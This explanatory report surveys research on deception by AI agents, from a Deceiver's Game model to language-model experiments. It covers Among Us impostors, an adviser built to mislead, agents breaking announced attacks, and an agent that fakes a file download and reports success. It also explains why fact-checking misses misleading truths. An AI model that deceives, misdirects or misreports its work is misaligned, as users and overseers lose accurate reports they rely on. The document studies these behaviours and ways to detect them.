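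In *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026), a deceiver's information can be "false, true, or anything in between", so the deceptive strategy covers misleading truths as well as lies. The game varies only deception, because it has no strategy for flattery or other manipulation that leaves beliefs true.

Three quantities determine the scores: what an agent gains by deceiving a truth-teller (β), what it loses by deceiving (θ), and what it loses by checking (γ). Each score is one agent's lead over the other, so the two scores in an encounter sum to zero. The table gives the row agent's score, without any penalty for exposed deceivers.

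| | Against a deceiver | Against a truth-teller | Against an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deceiver** | 0 | β − θ | γ − θ |
| **Truth-teller** | θ − β | 0 | γ |
| **Investigator** | θ − γ | −γ | 0 |

A truth-teller scores γ more than an investigator because both are honest but only the investigator loses points for checking. A deceiver gains nothing from an investigator, so whichever of the two loses fewer points to its own strategy scores higher.

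Song and colleagues set β at 0.5 and γ at 0.25. The outcome then depends on the cost of deceiving.

| Cost of deceiving, θ | Deceiver and truth-teller | Truth-teller and investigator | Investigator and deceiver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | Deceiver leads by 0.40 | Truth-teller leads by 0.25 | Deceiver leads by 0.15 | Deceivers beat both others |
| **0.4** | Deceiver leads by 0.10 | Truth-teller leads by 0.25 | Investigator leads by 0.15 | A cycle |
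| **0.6** | Truth-teller leads by 0.10 | Truth-teller leads by 0.25 | Investigator leads by 0.35 | Truth-tellers beat both others |

When deceiving has a cost of 0.1, deceivers do better than even the investigators that catch them, because checking has a higher cost than deceiving. When the cost of deceiving is 0.6, it exceeds what deceivers gain.

Between 0.25 and 0.5, the strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Deceivers spread when most agents are truth-tellers. Once deceivers are common, checking is worthwhile, and investigators replace them. When few deceivers are left, most checks waste money, so truth-tellers replace the investigators, and deceivers can spread again.

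In a large population where everyone meets everyone, all three strategies score equally in only one mixture. At θ = 0.4, that mixture is 50 per cent deceivers, 30 per cent truth-tellers and 20 per cent investigators. A deceiver then gains 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 from truth-tellers and loses 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 to investigators, so the two cancel out. The population tends to circle around this mixture.

Deceivers make up γ/β of the mixture, regardless of θ. Within the cyclic range, making deception harder by raising θ therefore leaves their share at 50 per cent and only replaces investigators with truth-tellers. Making checking easier does reduce the deceivers' share, which would be 20 per cent if γ were 0.1 instead of 0.25.

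### Adding agents that never change

An obvious remedy for deception is to add honest agents. Song and colleagues tested this by permanently fixing some agents' strategies. The other agents are adaptive. They meet these committed agents and can copy them, but the committed agents never copy anyone.

The simulations had 900 agents, with θ at 0.4 and no exposure penalty. On the square lattice, each agent dealt with four neighbours. In the scale-free network, agents had about four partners on average, but a few hubs had many more. In the fully connected population, every agent dealt with every other. An agent's score was the total from all its partners. For example, a deceiver on the lattice with four truth-telling neighbours scores 0.4. Each of those neighbours scores −0.1 if its other three partners are truth-tellers. If it compares itself with the deceiver, it copies the deceiver's strategy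 with a probability of about 99 per cent.

Each result is an average over the last 5,000 of 100,000 steps, across 20 runs. Each agent had about one chance per step to change its strategy, and very occasionally agents switched to a random one. Without these random switches, the lattice population cycled for a while, and then one strategy usually took over completely.

Committed truth-tellers made deception more common among the adaptive agents, while committed investigators made truth-telling more common. The table shows the number of committed agents at which each effect was largest.

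| Network | Committed truth-tellers | Resulting adaptive deceivers | Committed investigators | Resulting adaptive truth-tellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Square lattice** | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| **Scale-free** | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
| **Fully connected** | 30% | About 70% | 20% | About 80% |

Song and colleagues explain the first effect by saying that committed truth-tellers are ideal victims because they don't retaliate and never learn from being exploited. Investigators instead make deception unprofitable for the agents they meet.

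The payoffs suggest that committed truth-tellers also do harm by driving out investigators. A deceiver gains 0.1 from each truth-teller, while an investigator loses 0.25. If *T* is the share of truth-tellers in a fully connected population, deceivers outscore investigators by 0.5 × *T* − 0.15, so they do better once *T* exceeds 30 per cent. If committed truth-tellers alone exceed that share, investigators can't recover, and deceivers take over the rest of the population. By a similar calculation, truth-tellers always outscore deceivers once committed investigators exceed 20 per cent.

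The simulated effects peaked at exactly these thresholds. The reported percentages look like shares of the whole population, although Song and colleagues describe them as shares of the adaptive agents. Above the thresholds, nearly all adaptive agents should follow the winning strategy, and the reported 70 and 80 per cent match the shares of the population that were adaptive rather than committed. On the lattice, 85.1 per cent of all agents would likewise be nearly all of the 87 per cent that were adaptive.

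This affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that committed agents work best at an intermediate number and adding more can weaken the effect. If 40 per cent of agents are committed truth-tellers, deceivers can't exceed 60 per cent of the population, even if every adaptive agent deceives. At least in the fully connected case, the decline after the peak may result only from this limit. The opposite effects of truth-tellers and investigators don't depend on it.

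The scale-free result is striking because 2 per cent of the population is only 18 agents. Hubs may explain it, because their scores add up over many partners and can become much higher or lower than other agents' scores. But Song and colleagues placed the committed agents at random, so these runs don't show whether the result depends on committed agents occupying hubs.

They also assume that investigation never fails, which is a strong assumption when deceivers can mislead with true statements. If Cedar checked Alder's six delivery dates against the carrier's data, it would find them all correct. To uncover the deception, it would have to ask what Alder had left out.

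### A penalty that helps deceivers

Song and colleagues also tried an exposure penalty, ε, meant to leave a deceiver worse off when it meets an investigator. The cycle continued, but shifted towards mixtures of deceivers and investigators with few truth-tellers. They conclude that exposure penalties alone don't end the cycle or stabilise truth-telling.

With the penalty, the deceiver's score against an investigator is γ − θ − ε(γ − θ) = (1 − ε)(γ − θ). In the cyclic range, θ is larger than γ, so γ − θ is negative, and multiplying it by 1 − ε, which is between 0 and 1, brings it closer to zero. At θ = 0.4, a penalty of ε = 0.8 cuts the deceiver's loss from 0.15 to 0.03. The penalty therefore helps the deceiver and takes away most of the investigator's reward.

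The next table shows how this changes the mixture in which all strategies score equally. For comparison, the last row shows a real penalty, which adds a fixed 0.2 to the deceiver's loss and to the investigator's lead.

| Penalty | Deceiver's loss to an investigator | Deceivers | Truth-tellers | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.15 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| **ε = 0.4** | 0.09 | 57% | 20% | 23% |
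| **ε = 0.8** | 0.03 | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| **Fixed penalty of 0.2** | 0.35 | 36% | 50% | 14% |

The formula could be a misprint, but the program probably used it too, because the simulated populations moved away from truth-telling, as they would under that formula. The problem is in the payoffs as Song and colleagues print them, and may not apply to Sarkadi and Lewis's original game.

A higher ε works against deceivers only when deceiving takes less effort than checking. At θ = 0.1, an ε of 0.8 cuts their lead over investigators from 0.15 to 0.03, but they stay ahead unless ε exceeds 1.

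So these simulations aren't evidence that penalties fail to reduce deception. Penalties probably don't end the cycle, though. However severe the penalty, truth-tellers do better than investigators when deceivers are rare, and deceivers do better than truth-tellers when nobody checks. But a real penalty would shift the cycle towards honesty.

### When agents want to beat each other

This version of the game scores agents only by their lead over another agent, which favours deception. According to Song and colleagues, Sarkadi and Lewis found that deception becomes evolutionarily stable only when agents care about doing better than others, not just about their own payoffs. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few agents with a different strategy can't displace it.

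Suppose Alder spends 2 euros on a deception that costs Birch 10 and brings Alder nothing. An agent that cares only about its own income wouldn't do this. But Alder would lose 8 euros less than Birch, which might be worth it if their companies compete for the same customers. The simulations with committed agents therefore apply most directly to rivals, and less to agents whose principals only want cheap cartons.

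### Trust and the cost of deceiving

The Deceiver's Game has no trust variable, so it can show when deception spreads but not how deception affects trust. Deceivers exploit every truth-teller they meet, investigators check everyone, and no agent remembers who deceived it.

An earlier model, described in *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021), does include a form of trust. It treats shared knowledge as a public good, to which agents can contribute or not. Each contributor puts in 1 unit, and the program triples the total and divides it equally among all participants. If four out of five contribute, everyone receives 2.4, but the contributors' net gain is only 1.4. Open defectors don't contribute and risk punishment. Deceivers don't contribute either, but they pretend to, so they avoid the ordinary punishments.

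Trust here is the share of the population that isn't openly defecting. Deceivers count towards it because they pass as cooperators. One deduction from a deceiver's payoff is (1 − trust) × (1 − its communicative skill) for each agent it has to convince. With a skill of 0.5 and 30 open defectors among 100 agents, that is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15 per agent. If nobody defects openly, this deduction is zero, however many deceivers there are. The variable measures trust across the whole population, so it can't represent one agent trusting a second but not a third.

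Sarkadi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each version, with 100,000 games per simulation. Without deceivers, 99.8 per cent of agents became peer-punishers, which contribute and give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors individually. When agents could deceive, peer-punishers fell to 13 per cent, while deceivers rose to almost 30 per cent and open defectors to 32 per cent. Deceivers seem to have helped open defectors spread by displacing the agents that punished them.

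The researchers then introduced interrogators, which look for deceivers and punish them. Together with punishers who contribute to a common fund in advance, they reduced deceivers to about 21 per cent, but open defectors rose to 38 per cent. The interrogators replaced the peer-punishers, which had been very effective before, so the comparison doesn't show what interrogation alone would add. Cooperation recovered when decentralised institutions dealt with both deception and open defection case by case.

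Lower trust in strangers also helps cooperation recover from deception. Song and colleagues attribute this result to Sarkadi (2024), in which cooperation recovers if agents allow for being deceived when they decide how far to trust someone new. Song and colleagues add that giving up the usual assumption that others are honest is mentally demanding.

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), shows how trust could affect deception between two agents. A sceptical agent believes an answer only if its trust in the source is at least 0.75, while a credulous one needs only 0.25. The deceiver estimates its chance of success by multiplying its estimate of the target's trust by its confidence in its model of the target's mind. If these are 0.8 and 0.7, the estimated chance is 0.56. A reckless deceiver, which needs only 0.25, attempts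 the deception, but a cautious one, which needs 0.75, stays honest. In such a model, scepticism can discourage agents from attempting deception, as well as make their attempts fail.

Deception can also undermine cooperation by damaging reputations. Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016), in *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, studied agents whose cooperation depends on reputations spread through communication. When some agents deliberately misinformed others, the reputations lost coherence and cooperation collapsed. The Deceiver's Game leaves out this harm, because a deceiver there can exploit Birch but can't damage Cedar's reputation.

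### Detecting a more sophisticated opponent

Investigators always detect deceivers in the Deceiver's Game, but in *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) their success depends on how many levels of reasoning about other minds each side can manage. An agent may consider what another agent believes, what that agent believes about it, and so on. Investigators have to reason one level above deceivers to dominate them, which gives deceivers a reason to reason at a higher level too.

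Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) argue in *ℵ-IPOMDP* that less sophisticated agents are not necessarily defenceless, because an agent can notice that something is wrong without understanding how it is being deceived.

One of their examples is a game in which a sender repeatedly divides one unit of money. Each time, the receiver either accepts its share or rejects the offer, in which case neither gets anything. The receiver knows two basic kinds of sender. One starts with very low offers and improves them when the receiver rejects them, so the receiver does better by rejecting at first. The other makes random offers, and since rejecting them doesn't improve later ones, the receiver should accept every offer.

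A more sophisticated sender, which can simulate the receiver's reasoning, pretends to be random. It opens with a generous offer, which the first kind of sender would hardly ever make, and then offers very little, but the receiver keeps accepting. On average, the sender keeps 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expects, depending on the sender's preferences.

The trick works because a random sender chooses each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability, so any exact sequence of 12 offers is as likely as any other, including one generous offer followed by 11 mean ones. A receiver that checks only the probability of the exact sequence will find nothing suspicious. The sender deliberately creates a false belief about itself without making a false statement, by exploiting this weakness in the receiver's reasoning. This is both deception and manipulation under the working definitions,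 and Alon and colleagues use both words for it.

The proposed remedy is to compare the opponent's behaviour with what the receiver's beliefs predict. A random sender should offer about half on average, and has about a 4 in 100 million chance of offering 0.1 or less ten times in a row. The receiver can't represent a sender that is simulating it, but it can detect that this one isn't behaving like any sender it knows. It then stops relying on its beliefs about the sender and acts defensively, for example by refusing to play on. If the receiver rejects an offer of 0.1, it loses 0.1 and the sender loses 0.9, so the threat of rejection gives the sender a reason to make better offers.

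In this game and in a second, zero-sum game, the method reduced exploitation and made outcomes more equal. A deceiver that knows about the alarm may still manipulate it, but has less freedom to exploit the receiver. The alarm can also be too sensitive, and Alon and colleagues suggest a similar fault could explain some excessive suspicion in people.

Song and colleagues think that this defence works only against agents that care only about their own payoffs, and that deceivers willing to harm others at their own expense probably can't be deterred. The second game casts some doubt on the first part of that claim, because earning more and beating the opponent are the same thing there. Whether the defence deters an agent that only wants to stay ahead depends on who loses more when the victim walks away. Rejecting the offer of 0.1 wipes out the sender's lead. But if Alder only wanted to beat Birch,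 and Birch would lose more than Alder by ending their exchange of reports, Alder would have no reason to stop deceiving Birch.

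## Do language-model agents lie outright or mislead with true statements?

The designers of the reputation game decided in advance how its liars would lie, but language-model agents compose their own messages, so they can state a falsehood, leave something out, give a vague answer or frame true facts misleadingly. Experiments published in 2026 found all four forms. Agents playing a murder game were mostly vague, an adviser built to mislead relied mostly on framing, and agents competing for resources often announced one thing and did another. But each experiment used a different method to detect deception, and the method partly determined which form seemed most common.

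### Vague talk in a murder game

*Among Us* is a game with hidden roles. Most players are crewmates, who win by finishing their tasks or by voting out all the impostors. The impostors win if they kill enough crewmates that the two groups are equal in number. When a player reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors discuss whom they suspect and then vote on whom to eject.

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had copies of Llama 3.2, a language model Meta released in 2024, play 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us. They ran 100 games for each of 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors, with four to eight players per game. They told each agent its role, its aims and the rules, but did not instruct it to lie.

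Google's Gemini model first sorted 34,882 statements by the agents according to speech act, which is what a speaker does by saying something. A directive tries to get others to act ("let's check the electrical room"), a representative asserts a fact, a commissive makes a commitment, and an expressive conveys a feeling. In a trial with 50 statements, Gemini agreed with human coders 72 per cent of the time, as often as two human coders agreed with each other.

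About 98 per cent of the statements were labelled as directives. Impostors asserted facts slightly more often than crewmates did (1.7 per cent of statements compared with 0.5), as we might expect, since they have something to deny. The 98 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks, though, because Gemini labelled the whole set three times and all three labels matched for only 41 per cent of statements. If each run had labelled 98 per cent as directives, at least 94 per cent would have matched, so at least one run must have labelled far fewer as directives.

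Gemini also sorted statements into three types of deception:

- **Falsification** is stating something false. An impostor claims to have been in the medical bay when it was in the electrical room.
- **Concealment** is leaving out a relevant fact. An impostor reports that it finished its tasks, but not that someone died nearby.
- **Equivocation** is vague language that misleads while remaining technically true. An impostor mentions having been near the storeroom but is evasive about what it saw.

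Gemini was more consistent here. It agreed with the human coders on 86 per cent of the 50 trial statements, and its three runs gave the same label 87 per cent of the time. Of the statements coded as deceptive, 91.2 per cent were equivocation, 2.2 per cent falsification and 0.7 per cent concealment. The rest were missing or unintelligible.

Milkowski and Weninger think safety training explains this pattern, because it penalises open falsehoods but not hedging. That is plausible, but they tested only one model and did not compare it with a version without safety training.

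These statements were also probably not all deceptive. The coding scheme has three types of deception and a label for unusable text, but no label for an honest statement. Milkowski and Weninger also applied it to crewmates, who have no killings to conceal, and equivocation dominated there too. Much of the equivocation may be this model's usual vague phrasing. Since nearly all statements were directives, most of the equivocations must have been directives too. A proposal to check the electrical room is neither true nor false, so the 91 per cent can't be read as the share of true but misleading statements.

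The impostors won more often than the crew, but how they deceived doesn't seem to explain why. Equivocation made up 93.4 per cent of the deceptive statements in winning games and 90.5 per cent in losing games. Falsification made up 1.7 per cent in winning games and 2.3 per cent in losing games. Differences this small could easily arise by chance. The number of statements of each type didn't predict the winner either. The crew's chances of winning depended mainly on how many impostors there were and whether discussions ended in ejections.

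Games with more ejections contained more equivocation, with a correlation of 0.57. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as impostors becoming more evasive under suspicion. But games with more meetings have more statements of every kind and more chances to eject someone, which could produce the same correlation.

### An adviser built to mislead

Starace and Soule (2026), in *Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents*, avoided having to establish intent by building the deceiver themselves. The target is a character in a text-based role-playing game, played by a small Llama 3.1 model. The character has one of 36 profiles, each combining one of nine moral outlooks, from lawful good to chaotic evil, with one of four motives: wealth, safety, speed or wanderlust.

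At each location, the target can ask a question before it chooses an action. An adviser, also based on a language model, answers and tries to steer the target towards an action that goes against the target's profile. The researchers told the adviser the target's true profile, so the results show what a deceiver can do when it knows its target well. They analysed 2,863 games, half with the adviser and half without, with about 40 games for each profile in each condition.

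Starace and Soule classed 88.5 per cent of the adviser's 35,369 answers as misdirection, meaning true statements that draw attention to the action the adviser wants. For example, the adviser might describe every option truthfully but dwell on the features of one option that would appeal to the target. Another 10.5 per cent contained fabricated claims, and in the remaining 1 per cent the adviser failed to produce a usable answer.

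The paper describes the 88.5 per cent as a share of successful deceptions, but the count covers all answers, including those the target ignored. Targets took the recommended action only 61 per cent of the time. The 88.5 per cent figure therefore shows what the adviser tried, not that misdirection works better than fabrication.

The adviser's design also favoured misdirection, because the adviser was instructed to make its advice appealing but was never instructed to say anything false. Starace and Soule acknowledge that the result reflects this design, but they also credit safety training. A model free to choose how to mislead the target might have lied more.

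Some answers classed as misdirection are hard to accept as true. In one published example, the target asks how far away a knight is. The adviser replies that joining the knight's patrols would bring a steady income and might uncover hidden treasure. The room description printed with the example mentions the patrols, but no income or treasure. If such promises are false, the true share of fabrication is higher than 10.5 per cent.

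Starace and Soule measured the adviser's effect by scoring how well each target's behaviour fitted its profile, counting a game as a success if the score was at least 0.80. The success rate fell from 39.3 per cent without the adviser to 32.0 per cent with it. The effect depended on the target's motive.

| Target's motive | Success without adviser | Success with adviser | Drop in points | Advice followed |
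|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wanderlust** | 49.6% | 34.5% | 15 | 58.0% |
| **Safety** | 31.5% | 26.1% | 5 | 61.6% |
| **Speed** | 32.9% | 28.5% | 4 | 59.3% |
| **Wealth** | 42.9% | 38.8% | 4 | 66.0% |

Only the targets motivated by wanderlust showed a statistically significant drop, even though they followed the advice least often. Starace and Soule suspect that presenting an action as a chance to explore seldom works, but leads to very uncharacteristic choices when it does. Advice meant to harm a wealth-seeking target may also have accidentally served its interests. Monitoring only how often targets followed the advice would have made the wealth seekers look the most vulnerable.

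The results for moral outlook were less consistent. Chaotic good characters lost 18 points and neutral good ones 14, while lawful neutral ones did slightly better with the adviser. Individual profiles varied even more. The success rate of lawful neutral wealth seekers rose by 25 points, but such figures are unreliable because each condition had only about 40 games.

A more serious problem is that the targets in the comparison games had no adviser at all. Any stream of answers, even honest ones, might distract a small model from its profile, so we can't tell how much of the 7-point drop came from deception and how much from simply having an adviser. *Which Truths to Tell* (Starace, 2026), a dissertation covering the same work, gives the same shares of misdirection and fabrication but a drop from 71.6 to 57.8 per cent in "high-performance" games, so the effect may also depend on how one scores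 performance.

Targets that followed the adviser's advice were also about twice as likely to repeat much of its wording when they explained their choice. Starace and Soule call this causal evidence that the adviser influenced its targets, but a target that chose to join the patrols for its own reasons would also be likely to write "join the patrols".

The experiment varied deception and manipulation together. If a target comes to believe that an unsuitable action suits it, the adviser has deceived it. If the target chooses anything described as exploration without considering the consequences, the adviser has manipulated it by exploiting a weakness. Starace and Soule recorded what the targets did but didn't measure what they believed, so the results don't separate the two.

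### Attacks announced and attacks made

Agents told outright falsehoods much more often in an experiment reported in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026). Twenty agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini each controlled some industry and military forces. Each agent could attack its neighbours, about five on average. They all depended on a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. A run lasted up to 40 turns.

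In each turn, an agent declared to its neighbours whether it would attack in the next turn, and whom. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 declarations with what the agents then did, using runs with three starting levels of the biosphere. In some runs, the instructions explicitly allowed the agents to lie. In some, the agents also saw a summary of how truthful each neighbour's past declarations had been.

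A declaration counted as a lie if the agent's action didn't match it. An agent could bluff (announce an attack and not make it), divert (announce one target and attack another) or backstab (promise peace and attack).

By this measure, the share of false declarations rose from 44 per cent without permission to lie to 65 per cent with it. Most of the increase came from diversions, which doubled from 17 to 34 per cent of declarations, while bluffing rose modestly. Backstabbing stayed between about 0.4 and 2 per cent.

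A false declaration isn't necessarily a lie. An agent might sincerely plan to attack a neighbour, then drop the plan a turn later because the neighbour has built up its forces or someone else has eliminated it. The 44 per cent may include many such changes of plan. The rise of 21 points is better evidence of deliberate lying, since permission to lie gives an agent no obvious new reason to change its plans.

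The low figure for backstabbing is also hard to interpret because it is a share of all declarations. An agent can backstab only after promising peace, and such promises may have been uncommon, given more than 300 attacks in a typical run. The share of peace promises that agents broke would better show how far other agents could rely on those promises.

Showing agents their neighbours' past truthfulness hardly changed the overall rate of lying or the number of attacks, but it made backstabbing rarer. It also seemed to help the group, as the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 40 to 54 per cent when the agents had no permission to lie, and from 46 to 61 per cent when they had it.

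In runs without the record of past truthfulness, 40 per cent of agents survived when the instructions permitted lying, compared with 26 per cent when they didn't. This doesn't show that lies help a group, because permission may have changed the agents' behaviour in other ways, and Bhandary and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone believed the declarations.

The researchers also deceived the agents by falsely telling all of them that certain actions could restore the biosphere. They call this gaslighting, a word for making someone doubt their own perception or memory. In this report's terms it is deception, because it gives the agents a false belief about the rules. Every run included this deception, so the results don't show whether the false belief affected how much the agents lied to each other.

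### What each method can detect

Milkowski and Weninger identified deception by labeling text, Starace and Soule by knowing the deceiver's intent, and Bhandary and colleagues by comparing declarations with actions. The table applies these methods to things Alder, the purchasing agent, might do.

| What Alder does | Coding the text | Knowing the intent | Comparing declaration and action |
|---|---|---|---|
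| **Quotes 8 euros when its records say 10** | Only if the coder can see the records | Yes | No |
| **Promises to share its records, then refuses** | Only if the coder also sees what follows | Yes | Yes |
| **Sends only the six punctual delivery dates** | Only if the coder knows about the other four | Yes | No |
| **Keeps quiet about the supplier's debts** | No, as there is no message | Yes, if the silence is part of the plan | No |
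| **Truthfully praises Cedar so that it stops checking** | No | Yes, but probably as misdirection | No |

Comparing declarations with actions tests only statements about what the speaker will do, so it misses flattery and misleading truths such as the delivery dates. An agent in the sustainability game could get a perfect score for honesty and still mislead its neighbours about everything except its own attacks.

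A coder reading a transcript can identify a true statement that misleads if they know what the speaker left out. In a game, the log can supply that information, but in a real exchange it may exist only in Alder's files. True flattery would not fit any of the three types of deception in the *Among Us* study, because it involves no falsehood, vagueness or omission.

Classifying deception by intent covers every case, but the researchers know the intent only because they built the deceiver, and they wouldn't know it for an agent they find in use. This method also counts attempts that fail or even help the target, and it would group praise that leaves no false belief with misleading truths.

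All three methods examine the sender. None of the experiments directly measured what the receivers came to believe, so they counted only attempts at deception.

Comparing agents' declarations with their actions reveals more if researchers record a plan first. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. If an agent's plan differs from its announcement and it follows the plan, it intended to break its word before making the announcement. In the games where agents broke their word most often, they had planned to do so in over 90 per cent of cases. But when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played a game in which one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses, the figure was only 4.5 per cent.

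As Shi and colleagues point out, a written plan is only text that the model generates, and it may not reflect how the model reaches its decision. But plans do give researchers some evidence of deception by withholding information, which they would miss if they coded only the messages. In another experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, found that agents sent no deceptive message in 61 to 93 per cent of the rounds in which they had planned to deceive. They carried out the plan by withholding information instead.

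### Why checking facts isn't enough

If Starace and Soule classified the adviser's answers correctly, a perfect fact-checker would have flagged about one in ten of them and passed the 31,301 classed as misdirection.

Checking could even increase trust in an agent that misleads with true statements. Suppose Alder sends Birch ten carefully chosen facts, and Birch checks each against the carrier's data. All ten are correct, so Birch counts ten honest messages and no lies. Under the reputation formula, its trust in Alder is now (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 0.92. In the earlier example, Birch stopped placing test orders once it considered a report at least 80 per cent likely to be right, so checking the facts would lead it to drop that safeguard.

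Birch could find out what Alder had left out by asking for the complete list of deliveries or drawing its own random sample from the carrier's records. That is more work than confirming six dates, and Birch first has to realise that something might be missing. Even a complete list would not protect Cedar from flattery, because the praise is true and isn't about the supplier.

Careful wording can also hide who benefits from a proposal. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites an experiment by Dogra and colleagues in which a language model, acting as a lobbyist, worded amendments to legislation so that they favoured a company without containing false statements. Another model tried to identify the beneficiary. It had to work out what the amendments would do, because checking them for false claims would not have helped.

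Starace and Soule recommend monitoring how bad the outcomes are as well as how often an agent follows advice. Birch could track whether the deliveries Alder recommended arrived on time. This would work against lies, misleading truths and some flattery, but only after the damage began, and a bad result might also be due to bad luck.

Fact-checking remains useful against outright fabrication, which language models do produce. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that couldn't download a file because the download tool was unavailable. Some invented the contents, saved them as a file and told the user that the download had succeeded. Checking the tool's log would expose that lie, but checking only that the file existed would not, because the agent had created one.

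Statements about future actions fall between outright lies and misleading truths. Nobody can check an announced attack until the next turn, so the closest substitute for a fact-check in the sustainability game was the record of past truthfulness. The record made backstabbing rarer but did little to reduce bluffs and diversions, which were more common.

### Do deceptive roles show anything about ordinary behaviour?

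An impostor in *Among Us* is supposed to hide its role, and Starace and Soule built their adviser to mislead. Deception in these settings may be poor evidence of whether the models lie elsewhere, just as bluffing at poker is poor evidence of whether a player lies to colleagues. The same concern applies to *The Traitors*, another game with hidden roles.

The objection is right about how often models deceive, because experiments with assigned roles don't give a rate for ordinary work. They can show that a model is able to mislead and how it does so in that role. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi and colleagues accept that documented examples have established the ability, and say the open question is under what conditions models use it.

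Experiments in which agents can lie but have no instruction to do so give a partial answer. In the sustainability game, 44 per cent of declarations were false, although the agents had no permission to lie. But the agents were still competing in a game that rewarded attacks, and some of the false declarations were probably changes of plan rather than lies.

*When Agents Lie* tests a wider range of incentives. Groups of five copies of the same model played six games for ten rounds each, with 20 repetitions per game. The models were GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude never acted against its announcement in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, but did so 61.9 per cent of the time in a game that needed a volunteer. Llama's rate ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent. Shi and colleagues conclude that deception isn't a fixed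 property of a model. This also means that the rate in one game is a poor guide to the rate in another.

Some of these broken announcements did no obvious harm. In a game where diners split the bill equally, each does better by ordering an expensive meal, but all do better if everyone orders a cheap one. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both ordered a different meal from the one they had announced in more than 96 per cent of cases. The GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, while the Llama agents announced expensive meals, ordered cheap ones and ended up with higher payoffs. Agents can therefore make false announcements at a high rate whether they are cooperating or exploiting each other.

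The procedure may also have encouraged agents to deceive, because it asked each agent to state its intended action and its planned announcement separately, which suggests that the two might differ. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi and colleagues therefore used a resource-gathering simulation with free conversation and no mention of deception or strategy. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, and the researchers collected 6,000 observations, each covering one agent in one round.

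Deception appeared in 28.65 per cent of messages between agents whose goals fully agreed, compared with 21.65 per cent between competing agents. The gap was much larger per opportunity than per message, because competitors withdrew from communication and hoarded resources. Among agents with shared goals, unplanned deception was about four times as common as planned deception, while among competitors the ratio was roughly reversed. An unplanned falsehood that brings the speaker no gain may be a mistake or an exaggeration, so the result for competitors is stronger evidence of strategic deception, even though they deceived in fewer messages.

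*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) also reports that agents lied about whether they intended to cooperate, in cooperative rather than adversarial games.

Another way to answer the objection is to give a model the same task with and without a reason to deceive. *DecepEval* (2026) does this with 1,532 test cases from 28 professional scenarios. The altered versions add pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. Across nine leading models, these additions increased deception, even in models that rarely deceived in the neutral versions. A low rate in neutral tests therefore doesn't show how an agent will behave when it has a reason to deceive, such as a discount for its company for every customer the agent brings in.

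These experiments give better evidence about whether models deceive without being told to than about whether they prefer misleading truths. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), which studies deception in response to harmless requests, starts from a psychological definition that covers concealing, fabricating or otherwise manipulating information, but its own definition for language models keeps only concealing and fabricating. Under the narrower definition, a model that answered every harmless request with complete but slanted facts would not count as deceptive.

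## How does trust between language-model agents break, and does it recover?

Suppose Birch finds out that one of Alder's reports was wrong. Birch can start checking Alder's reports, check everyone's, or carry on as before. If Alder is then reliable for months, Birch may gradually stop checking again. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) follows language-model agents through these phases in a survival game. It builds on Chen's earlier preprint, *Trust under fire* (2026), which reported that agents in a single-model setting checked their teammates too much after a failure. The later study compares six models, which react quite differently.

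### Paying to check a teammate

Four agents, A, B, C and D, play a series of escape games. Each agent has an arithmetic puzzle and knows only its own answer. The four answers together form a password. For the other puzzles, an agent sees which agents endorse an answer, but not the answer itself.

In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it independently, or submit a password. A correct password frees all surviving agents, and a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates one agent at random, so agents that keep checking also risk elimination. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score.

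A, B and C all run on the model under test. D follows a script that sets which games it answers wrongly. Chen counts how many checks the agents pay for and what share of them concerns D's puzzle. Some models are more cautious than others whatever their teammates do, so Chen compares each model with a version of itself that remembers nothing from earlier games. Trust is how much less the model checks than that version does. Because this measures behaviour, it avoids the problems that Buyl and colleagues found with questionnaires.

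D's violation is a wrong answer. D has no motive and sends no misleading messages, so it is inaccurate rather than dishonest. The other agents never see the wrong answer and have to infer it when two agents endorse different answers to the same puzzle, or when a teammate dies after submitting a password.

### How trust forms and breaks

The table gives the average number of checks per game. The last column leaves out the game in which D was wrong.

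| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| **GPT-5.1** | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

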